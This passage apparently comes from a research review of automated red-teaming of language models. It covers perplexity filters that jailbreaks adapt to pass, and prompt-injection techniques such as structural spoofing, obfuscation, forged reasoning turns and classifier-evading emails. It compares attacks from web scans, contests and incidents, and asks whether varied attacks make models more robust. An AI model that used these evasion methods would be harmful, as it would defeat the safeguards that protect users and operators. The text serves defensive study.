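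These filters gave designers a reason to reward readable attacks. Lee and colleagues, whose GFlowNet attacker favours ordinary prose, argued in 2024 that an attack must look natural to be effective because simple filters stop unnatural ones. Such filters did stop GCG's original strings, but an attacker who knows about a filter may be able to get past it without writing ordinary prose.

### One scale for text and computing

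Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested this by making five jailbreak methods pass the same filter. The filter uses no neural network. It relies on counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

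Here $C$ is the number of times a token or pair of tokens occurs. This is an *N-gram* model with $N = 2$. The scale is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pairs made a text improbable.

The filter calculates perplexity over each run of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any run reaches 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below. The window must be short because an average over the whole prompt can hide a burst of gibberish. If 190 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 4 and ten gibberish tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the whole prompt's perplexity is only 7.4.

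Boreiko and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations needed to produce each attack. They then adapted each method to use only text that passes the filter. The table gives average success rates across ten small open models.

| Attack | How it searches | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random changes to a string inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
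| GCG | Gradient-guided changes to a string | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable opening | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Adds tokens that a language model finds likely | 10% | 10% |

When the researchers filtered the original attacks without adapting them, the success rates of PRS and GCG fell to almost zero, so the three more readable methods ranked highest. Adapting the attacks restored the original order. PRS also needed the least computing for its success rate. A developer who rejected PRS and GCG because their published attacks were gibberish would have missed the two strongest methods. The order varied by model, and AutoDAN beat GCG against a few.

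The filter still helped protect some targets. On Llama-2-7B, it cut PRS's success rate from 82% to 63%. In a smaller test with a stricter limit, which rejected one in twenty ordinary texts, PRS had difficulty exceeding 25%. A separate test compared a filter based on token counts with one based on the target's own perplexity, each set to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. PRS succeeded 62% of the time against both, but used about 4.5 times as much computing against the perplexity filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a perplexity filter makes a model look secure mainly because attacks on the model take so much computing to find.

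PRS could adapt to the filter without writing like a person. Against Llama-2-7B, it moved towards more common pairs of tokens and used few pairs that were missing from the filter's data. A model that scores each token based only on the previous one can give low perplexity to a string of common pairs that makes no sense as a whole.

The filter also rejected well-formed text in other languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests, it rejected 29% of them in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in the original English. The filter's counts come from a dataset that is officially English-only. An attacker rewarded for low perplexity by this measure would learn to avoid Finnish, even though a Finnish-speaking adversary could write in it.

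### The most likely path to a failure

Engineers who test aircraft care about likelihood for a different reason. In a simulator, an adversary with enough control can almost always cause a crash, just as an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for the most likely route to a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing.

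At each step their adversary chooses a *disturbance* $x$, such as a gust of wind or another aircraft's manoeuvre. Its reward in situation $s$ is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed reward for a failure and $d$ measures how far the simulation was from one. The last line rewards likely disturbances. Because the logarithms add up, maximizing their sum also maximizes the probability of the whole sequence. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.125, while two at 0.9 and one at 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.008. If both sequences end in a near collision, the adversary prefers the first.

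This method needs a model of how likely each disturbance is, $p(x \mid s)$, built from expert knowledge or data. A version for language models would need a model of what people type to a chatbot, or of what an agent finds in web pages and email.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, used the defender itself as that model. The defender was a version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, which continued conversations that began with ordinary Reddit posts. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $x$ the attacker's text and $y$ the defender's continuation, the reward is

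$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x,y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{def}}(x \mid s)}{|x|}$$

where $u$ is a classifier's unsafety score, $|x|$ is the length of the attacker's text, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The last term rewards text with low perplexity under the defender.

The attacker drew unsafe continuations 39% of the time, with a typical perplexity of about 39. For an untrained attacker, the figures were 2.6% and 21. Prompts that people had written to provoke chatbots had a typical perplexity of about 72. Hardy and colleagues accept that fluent text isn't the same as likely text. But perplexity measures how likely the defender is to write a prompt. If it rates human writing as less likely than the attacker's, we can't use it to judge which attacks people are likely to write.

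Text also has many more variants than most flight manoeuvres. Suppose one failing prompt has a probability of one in a billion, and a million rewordings of another failing prompt each have a probability of one in a trillion. Together, the rewordings are a thousand times as likely to occur as the first prompt, but a search for the single most likely failure would return the first prompt.

A more basic difference is that a hostile user looks for the input the software handles worst, while wind gusts occur regardless of how the software handles them. Likelihood under ordinary use is suitable for finding failures that ordinary users would trigger, but it is little help in predicting what someone trying to break the chatbot will send. That would require an input model built from records of real attacks.

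### Natural prompts for odd behaviour

How often users meet a failure depends on two probabilities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

The first is the chance that someone sends prompt $x$, and the second is the chance that the target then fails. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures with a high $p(x)$. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has done more work on the second probability.

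Its researchers train *investigator agents*, language models that write prompts to draw out a described behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a version that first learns to infer prompts from responses, and is then trained with reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more likely. The aim is to sample prompts in proportion to their probability given the behaviour. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to $p(x)\,P(\text{behaviour} \mid x)$, so the result still depends on $p(x)$, an assumption about which prompts are normal.

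Rare behaviours are hard to learn from because nearly every attempt earns no reward. In 2025, Transluce addressed this with the *propensity bound* (PRBO), which its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes as a lower bound on how often, and how fully, a model's responses meet a criterion. Transluce used it to train investigators to write realistic prompts in natural language.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, explain the mechanism. The trainers sample responses from a modified target that shows the behaviour readily, then correct for how likely the original target was to give those responses. If $p$ is the original target, $q$ the modified one and $S$ a score between 0 and 1, a bound of this kind is

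$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log S(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the modified target always gives the same odd reply, which scores 1, and the original gives it once in 1,000 tries. The bound is then $\log 0.001$. If a new wording makes the original give that reply twice in 1,000 tries, the bound rises by $\log 2$, and the investigator gets a clear signal that the new wording is better. A batch of 64 ordinary samples would include the odd reply only 6% of the time with the old wording and 12% with the new.

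The bound contains no term for how likely the prompt is, so any realism has to come from elsewhere, such as the investigator's instructions or a penalty for moving the investigator away from its starting model.

The method has a mixed record as a training signal. Burzyński and colleagues tried it on requests that two open models are trained to refuse. When they used a separate investigator for each behaviour, it produced successful attacks in only one of 12 combinations of behaviour and target, often because the investigator refused to write attacks. When they trained one investigator on eight behaviours, it succeeded in 60% of attempts at unfamiliar behaviours against one target and 63% against the other. Training directly on the targets gave success rates of 7% and 56%. Their modified target differed from Transluce's, so this isn't an exact repeat of Transluce's experiments.

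Transluce has since applied automated search much more widely. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each triggered by a single user prompt. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up a user's name, and others are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. The researchers sampled many responses to estimate $P(\text{failure} \mid x)$, how often each behaviour appears when the prompt is given, and the rates run from about 1% to nearly 100%. It is still unknown how often people send such prompts, though many of the published examples read like ordinary requests for advice.

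In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the whole sum, but for a prompt distribution they define themselves. Their program, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into prompts using a second language model's token embeddings. It keeps the prompts that draw the most severe responses, samples similar ones, and repeats. For example, if a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the failure has a probability of one in 1,000.

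Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often 12 models give extremely long answers, and also tested ten of them for repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. The program picks each token by its position in the embedding space, so the tokens don't have to form a sentence. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses prompts much more like real users' prompts, but Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

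### Hidden from whom?

An attacker trained to be stealthy learns different things depending on whether it is penalized for detection by a filter, by the target or by a human reader.

An attacker trained against a filter learns what that filter fails to catch. This is useful if the developer uses the same filter in production, because real adversaries will also look for its gaps. But the adapted PRS attacks suggest that this training doesn't teach the attacker to write text that people would find normal.

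A target detects an attack when it recognizes a harmful request or a planted instruction and declines to act on it. An ordinary reward for success already penalizes detected attacks, because they fail, so the attacker learns to disguise its purpose. In one training run that Burzyński and colleagues examined, the prompts shifted from openly adversarial scenarios to academic and educational ones as the target became harder to attack. The reward had no term for natural text, but a KL penalty kept the attacker close to its starting model.

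An extra penalty for refusals can mislead the attacker, because an attack can avoid refusal and still fail. When *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) added a standard prompt injection to requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, but the success rate stayed at about 54%. An attacker rewarded for avoiding refusals could also make its requests so mild that the target has no reason to refuse.

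Human readers are the hardest to include in training because a person can't read every attack in a long run. Trainers would have to substitute a language model, which the attacker would learn to fool. People also never see some of what an agent reads, such as parts of a web page's code, and gibberish is as well hidden there as prose. But a person may notice the result of an attack without reading it. AutoInject's attacks often left the user's own task undone, which would arouse suspicion however natural the text was.

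These kinds of stealth can conflict. An encoded instruction may get past a filter for forbidden words, and a capable target may understand it, but it will look bizarre to anyone who opens the page.

### RedCodeAgent's stealth ratings

RedCodeAgent attacks coding agents by combining existing jailbreak tools with a memory of past successes. Guo and colleagues rated its prompts as stealthier than those of four other methods. They also measured how often each method still worked after they added one of two defences, which tests stealth against a filter more directly.

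| Attacker | Stealth rating (0–5) | Success, no added defence | With LlamaFirewall | With Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCodeAgent | 2.33 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 71.1% |
| AdvPrompter | 2.20 | 46.4% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| AutoDAN | 2.19 | 29.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| AmpleGCG | 2.09 | 41.1% | 28.3% | 39.6% |
| GCG | 2.04 | 54.7% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Unaltered requests | not rated | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.3% |

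Guo and colleagues had a language model score each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 5, then subtracted the score from 5 to get the stealth ratings. Its instructions cover risk and malicious intent, but not whether the text looks strange or whether anyone would notice it. A harmless question followed by a line of gibberish would therefore count as perfectly stealthy. This may be why GCG, whose strings any reader would notice, scores only 0.29 points below RedCodeAgent.

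The ratings probably come closest to measuring whether a target would recognize a request as harmful. RedCodeAgent replaces alarming words with neutral ones, and in most tests coding agents refused its requests less often than those from other methods. But the researchers report no human ratings or margins of error, and first and second place are only 0.13 points apart.

The added defences complicate the ranking further. AmpleGCG lost almost a third of its successes to LlamaFirewall but under 4% to Llama Guard 3, so how well an attack evades detection depends heavily on the filter. RedCodeAgent lost nothing to LlamaFirewall, but that defence also stopped very few of the unaltered requests, even though they were not disguised.

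A test of whether people notice attacks would mix the attacks with ordinary prompts or web pages and ask readers to find them. It would also have to count false alarms, because a reader who marks everything as suspicious would catch every attack.

### What a fluency reward can hide

Real attackers use odd formatting and encodings, and PIAtlas has a class for obfuscation. Such text often has high perplexity, so a fluency reward discourages it even when it works. Suppose an attacker's reward is its success rate minus a quarter of the natural logarithm of its perplexity. A plain-language attack with a perplexity of 20 succeeds 30% of the time, and an encoded one with a perplexity of 1,000 succeeds 90% of the time. Their rewards are −0.45 and −0.83, so training favours the plain-language attack even though it works only a third as often.

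Rewarding fluency can hide a model's worst weakness. The forged conversation turns that worked well against Gemini 3.8 Flash contain markers rare in ordinary writing, so a strong fluency reward could have kept an attacker from using them.

Whether text is unusual also depends on where it appears. Web pages contain code, tables and long tracking links, and email attachments are sent as blocks of encoded characters. A model of ordinary prose may assign low probability to all of these, even though they are normal in web pages and emails. Trainers who want an attack to blend in could compare it with other text from the same kind of source.

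Fluency rewards are useful for keeping attackers away from gibberish that a judge wrongly marks as a success. But even a simple fluency cutoff like Stable-GFlowNet's can exclude encoded attacks, so correcting the judge is better where possible. A developer who runs a perplexity filter in production should train the attacker against that filter at its actual threshold. Without such a filter, the developer has little reason to make the attacker write fluent prose.

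## Do learned attacks resemble what real attackers do?

Trainers use fluency and likelihood as substitutes for evidence about real attackers, although such evidence exists in chatbot logs, contests, web scans and security incident reports. Each source covers different people, and their attacks differ so much that no single description fits them all. Judging by the published examples, GPT-Red's attacks look a lot like those of skilled contestants and very little like most injections researchers have found on websites.

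### Users, contestants and bug hunters

In a 2024 project called WildTeaming, Jiang, Rao and colleagues collected jailbreaks from logs of real chatbot conversations. They sorted the users' tactics into about 5,700 clusters, then had language models combine several tactics into new attacks. The logs came from free chatbots that recorded conversations with their users' permission. Anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid such a service, so the logs probably contain more curious users than criminals.

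Contests attract more skilled people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which expert red teamers attacked agents built on 22 models. They submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and over 60,000 of them (about 3%) made an agent break its rules.

A contest's rules shape the attacks people submit, just as a reward shapes a learned attacker's output. Contestants also don't risk arrest. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A working injection earned 5,000 points, minus one for every token submitted, and the shortest working injection in each challenge won a cash prize. This scoring gave contestants a reason to shorten their attacks that real attackers wouldn't have. Contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which outsiders usually can't.

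Companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses, so the reports skew toward the kinds of weakness the companies pay for. Few companies publish all the reports they receive, so outsiders can learn little from bounties about how common each technique is.

### What people plant on websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had already published. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, taken from an October 2025 copy of the public web, for 3,963 suspicious phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. After removing tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected machines.

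The researchers inferred the purpose of each injection from its text. Some had several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal secrets | 13 |

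Many of the people behind these injections want to keep AI systems from copying their websites, or to catch bots filling in forms. They are not attackers in the usual sense. Even the disruptive injections are mostly requests for useless output, such as a list of random numbers. But 1,040 of the injections promote particular content or products, so the kettle seller from the earlier example has real counterparts.

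The wording is very repetitive. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and 99% directly tell the model to replace its task with another. The search method partly explains the 99% figure, because many of the search phrases were commands of this kind. The search would probably have missed a page that calmly told shopping agents that their operator had approved its product. It could also miss injections in other languages, in images, on pages that require a login, and on sites that show them only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound.

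To test the injections, they asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Another 13% of runs ended in errors, mainly because the page was too long for the model. The success rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that showed the injection was hidden from human readers.

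Wallace and colleagues report that early in its training, GPT-Red wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions, and that it later moved on to more elaborate attacks. Most of the injections found on the web resemble GPT-Red's early attacks.

Google's threat researchers searched copies of web pages too. According to SecurityWeek, they found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimization and some malicious attacks. They left social media for a separate study. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying they saw few advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. They took this as a sign that attackers had not yet adopted that research on a large scale.

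This may be changing. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks on obfuscated injections in its monitoring data. A search for known phrases could easily miss these injections.

### Attackers who face a live defence

The PIAtlas taxonomy allows a more precise comparison of these sources. It sorts injections into six classes by how an attacker constructs them, and one attack can belong to several classes. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis classified 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, and thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. LLMail-Inject was a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences, which included classifiers and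 a language-model judge.

| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

The benchmarks researchers commonly use to test agents are narrower than average. ASB and InjecAgent cover only two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of the four contains scenario framing, so a defence that passes all of them may never have been tested against an injection set inside a game or a story.

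One benchmark, ASB, accounts for part of the gap between benchmarks and contestants. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates and contains essentially no social engineering. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates that use social engineering would rise from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the contestants' 67%. The share that use obfuscation would rise only from 5% to about 9%, so the gap in obfuscation would remain.

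The contest figures also include attempts that failed. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest succeeded. Contestants may have used obfuscation so often because it got past the classifiers, or because they were desperate and tried everything.

The attacks in the disclosed incidents are built more like those in the benchmarks than those in the contest. Thirteen cases are too few for firm conclusions, and most come from systems connected to tools, but they fit the idea that attackers disguise their text when a defence forces them to and otherwise write plain instructions. For example, someone could take over a programmer's computer through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by putting a plain instruction in a source-code comment. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, had to get past a classifier, so its email was worded as routine steps for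 the human recipient and didn't look like a message to an AI system.

Many of these incidents depended on a trick for getting text to the model or getting stolen data out. GPT-Red can't discover most such tricks because its trainers choose where each attack is inserted. A learned attacker can therefore miss the route a criminal would take, even if it writes better injections than any criminal.

GPT-Red's wording is closer to that of the contestants. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks, and at least six of them imitate a trusted format, such as a system message, the target's own reasoning or an error report from a tool. All of these would count as structural spoofing under PIAtlas, and 76% of the LLMail-Inject templates also use it. But eight examples are too few to establish a rate, and Wallace and colleagues do not classify the rest of GPT-Red's attacks.

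### People against machines

Two experiments compared people and machines on the same scenarios, with opposite results.

| Scenarios | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 indirect prompt injection challenge, against GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% (GPT-Red) |
| 29 AgentDojo scenarios, all contestants counted together | 100% | 69% (evolutionary search) |
| The same 29 scenarios, best single contestant who tried them all | 75% | 69% (evolutionary search) |

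The first row uses scenarios from a public challenge that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025 and described in 2026. Wallace and colleagues removed the contestants' attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, but it could test drafts on the target before submitting an attack.

Part of GPT-Red's lead over the contestants comes from testing drafts of its attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built GPT-Red from, roughly matched the contestants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still.

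It isn't clear how Wallace and colleagues counted the contestants' successes. OpenAI's announcement says people succeeded in 13% of scenarios, while the paper compares average attack success rates. If the 13% is an average over individual attacks, many more than 13% of the scenarios may have had at least one successful human attack.

Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show GPT-Red is generally better than people, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The experiment couldn't have revealed such an advantage, since both the people and GPT-Red worked on scenarios that someone else had designed.

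Nasr and colleagues, who ran the other comparison in October 2025, give several reasons why contests between people and machines mislead:

- **Skill.** Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some people submit the same thing over and over, perhaps with a script. An average over all submissions makes people look weaker than the best of them are.
- **Cost.** A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. Counting attempts makes people look efficient, while counting hours might favour the program.
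- **Numbers.** The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any contestant broke it, and up to 500 people tried each one. The search program had a single run per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.
- **Effort.** People spend more time on some scenarios than on others, while the program had the same limit of 800 attempts on each.

When hundreds of people attack a model, even a small chance of success per person can add up to a large chance for the group. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions got past GPT-5 Mini, but the group still gets full credit for breaking it.

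The comparison with individuals avoids this problem but has very little data, because only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. One beat the search program and the other two did worse.

Automated attackers have found new kinds of attack, but neither the two experiments nor the evidence below shows whether they find more than people do. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in their search program's attacks that was completely new to the literature or the internet. Later, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attacker uncovered a new class of injections, and GPT-Red found forged reasoning without copying it from a published attack.

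### Four ways to train on human attacks

Trainers who want a learned attacker to behave more like real ones can show it examples of real attacks. WildTeaming did something similar when it gave language models tactics from users and asked for new combinations. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy, although they judged this by reading its attacks. Examples are easy to provide and replace, but their influence may fade during training if other attacks earn more reward.

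A longer-lasting method is to train the starting model on real attacks, then use a KL penalty to keep the attacker close to it. The attacker's behavior then depends on whose attacks the starting model learned. If obfuscated attacks earn 0.1 more reward than other attacks and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal attacker's odds of using obfuscation are $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7, times the starting model's odds.

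| Source of the starting model's attacks | Share obfuscated before training | Share obfuscated after training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5% | 13% |
| LLMail-Inject contestants | 69% | 86% |

Both attackers have the same reward and target, but one rarely uses obfuscation and the other nearly always does. There is little direct evidence about how well this method works. Perez and colleagues tested KL penalties with a general-purpose starting model, not one trained on real attacks. PIPETTE-Red learned from existing injections before reinforcement learning, but these came from a benchmark.

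Trainers can also reward resemblance directly. They would train a classifier to distinguish real attacks from the learned attacker's, then pay the attacker for fooling it. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and makes the best possible guess, the probability it gives to attack $y$ being real is

$$D(y) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{real}}(y) + p_{\text{learned}}(y)}$$

Suppose the classifier can recognize only an attack's technique. If claims of authority make up 20% of real attacks and 60% of the learned attacker's, each attack that uses one scores 0.25. If obfuscation makes up 20% of real attacks and 5% of the learned attacker's, each obfuscated attack scores 0.8. The reward therefore pushes the attacker towards techniques it uses less often than real attackers do. A real classifier would use many features besides technique, and the attacker might learn to copy people's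 spelling mistakes instead of changing its mix of techniques.

GPT-Red's training applies a limited version of this idea by giving no reward for jailbreaks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. But this check compares attacks with ordinary conversations, not with real attacks, and Wallace and colleagues don't report what happens without it.

The last method is to weight techniques by how often real attackers use them. Multiplying the reward by these weights doesn't produce the right mix, because the attacker would still maximize its reward by using only the technique with the highest weighted reward. Trainers would have to assign techniques in the desired proportions, as Beutel and colleagues assign goals, and check that the attacker followed the assignment. There appears to be no published test of such weights, though AutoPI shows that a language model can follow assigned techniques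 fairly well.

Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, a template that asks the model to repeat a fixed string forever accounts for 7% of injections but appears on half of the affected hosts. A template that asks for a story accounts for 10% of injections but appears on only two hosts. A developer who counted injections would give the story template more weight than the repetition template, while one who counted hosts would almost ignore it.

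Frequency also doesn't measure harm. The collection contains nearly 700 disruptive injections for every one that tries to steal secrets, but a single stolen password can do more harm than thousands of random numbers. For benchmarks, Damianakis and Psounis recommend almost the opposite of frequency weights, with extra examples of obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, the three rarest classes in the benchmarks they studied.

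### What imitation costs

All four methods rely on records of past attacks, which go out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 challenge against GPT-5.6, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and none of the human attacks worked. GPT-Red, which could adapt to the new model, succeeded in just under 4% of attempts on the same scenarios. An attacker that faithfully imitated the contestants' old attacks would probably have had no success. The contestants might have done better if they had been able to try again against GPT-5.6.

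Real attackers are also changing their tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on investigations of security incidents, describes adversaries shifting towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. If more of them use language models to write injections, attacks that people wrote by hand in 2025 will become a poorer guide to what agents face.

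The records are also skewed towards attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose half of all injections are crude commands and half are subtle, and a scan finds 90% of the crude ones and 5% of the subtle ones. Crude commands will make up about 95% of the records. An attacker trained to match those records would learn to write the attacks that existing tools catch. Contests and bug bounties avoid this bias because people submit their attacks voluntarily, but they miss people who use their attacks instead of reporting them.

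The more closely an attacker imitates recorded attacks, the less likely it can also be to discover new ones. Before anyone had published an attack with forged reasoning, a perfect classifier of real attacks would have given such an attack a score of zero. A starting model trained on real attacks would almost never have written one, and a list of weights would have had no entry for it.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback by using real attacks as a minimum standard instead of examples to copy. They can replay every recorded attack against each new version of the target, which needs no learned attacker. They can also load the records into PIPETTE-Red's dictionary before training, so that techniques people already use earn little extra credit.

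## Does a more varied attacker produce a more robust model?

Developers collect successful attacks partly to train models to resist them, and they want the trained models to resist attacks nobody has collected too. If a collection holds thousands of versions of one trick, training on it may protect the model against that trick and little else. A more varied collection should protect it better, and most of the evidence supports this. But researchers who changed the variety of their attacks usually changed something else as well.

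### The larger collection gave the weaker agent

In their PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues saved every working injection that RL-Hammer and PISmith found in the 560 training scenarios. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios and supplied 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were almost the same size, with 1,783 injections from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

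He and colleagues then retrained fresh copies of each target on each collection in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the agent learns to copy the actions the original model took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it acts for itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the injected one.

The test used 40 AgentDojo scenarios and three attacks that were not used in this training. ChatInject's injections are fixed, while TAP and a genetic search rewrite theirs up to about 250 times per scenario. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column also includes PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for techniques that its earlier successes don't explain.

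| Target and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four settings, all except Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning, PISmith's larger collection left the agent easier to hijack than RL-Hammer's did. Only the first row has a large gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). In the other rows, the two collections differ by one or two scenarios. Even if two agents were equally easy to hijack, chance would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in twelve, assuming the 40 scenarios were independent.

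The scenarios aren't independent, either. All ten from AgentDojo's workplace-chat suite have the same planted goal. He and colleagues also picked scenarios in which simple injections had already worked on the unprotected Qwen3-4B, because running both searches on all 420 available scenarios could take 209,160 agent runs for each defence. The rates therefore don't measure the agent's average vulnerability.

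Lost ability may explain part of the gap in the first row, because an agent that gives up more often is harder to hijack. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's and 61.9% for the original model.

He and colleagues don't show that PISmith's attacks were less varied than RL-Hammer's. By their measure, both attackers stopped finding new techniques early. The two also use different learning methods and make different numbers of attempts per scenario. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that variety caused the difference, though it is a good reason not to judge a training set by how many successes it contains.

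PIPETTE-Red's column is better evidence. Training on its attacks produced the most resistant agent in every row. Across all four, the test attacks succeeded in 15 of 160 scenarios, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's collection and 43 for PISmith's. Lost ability doesn't explain this resistance, since the agent trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also completed more ordinary tasks in seven of the eight comparisons with a rival's collection, and was one percentage point behind in the eighth.

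But PIPETTE-Red's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they came from more of the training scenarios. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause of the differences. They could have tested this by retraining on equal numbers of attacks from each collection, drawn from the same scenarios.

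Damianakis and Psounis cite a jailbreak study, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which found that training on a wider range of attack skills improved robustness to unseen attacks even when the training set stayed the same size. They leave the equivalent test of AutoPI's injections to future work.

### Can narrow training make a model worse?

Damianakis and Psounis also cite a case in which training on repetitive attacks seems to have backfired. It comes from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the four researchers behind PIPETTE. They added RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered on two templates, to a training set of fixed injections and retrained Qwen3-4B. The success rate of InjecAgent, an attack family absent from training, then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

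The 25.7% is the rate before any adversarial training, not after training without the clustered attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that clustering caused the rise. But the average success rate over five families of fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

Two of the five families in that average are the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered, so the average is weak evidence of broader robustness. Against the untrained model, those two succeeded 27.4% and 41.9% of the time. If training had stopped both completely and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen to 19.4%, almost exactly the measured figure. The model may therefore have learned to resist little beyond those two templates, although it did gain some wider protection, since the genetic search's success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

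The same paper comes closest to testing a reward for variety by itself. In it, He and colleagues trained RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new techniques and divided each run into phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it with ChatInject. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% for the first phase's defender to 25% for the last. With the reward, the rate fell from 50% to 20%.

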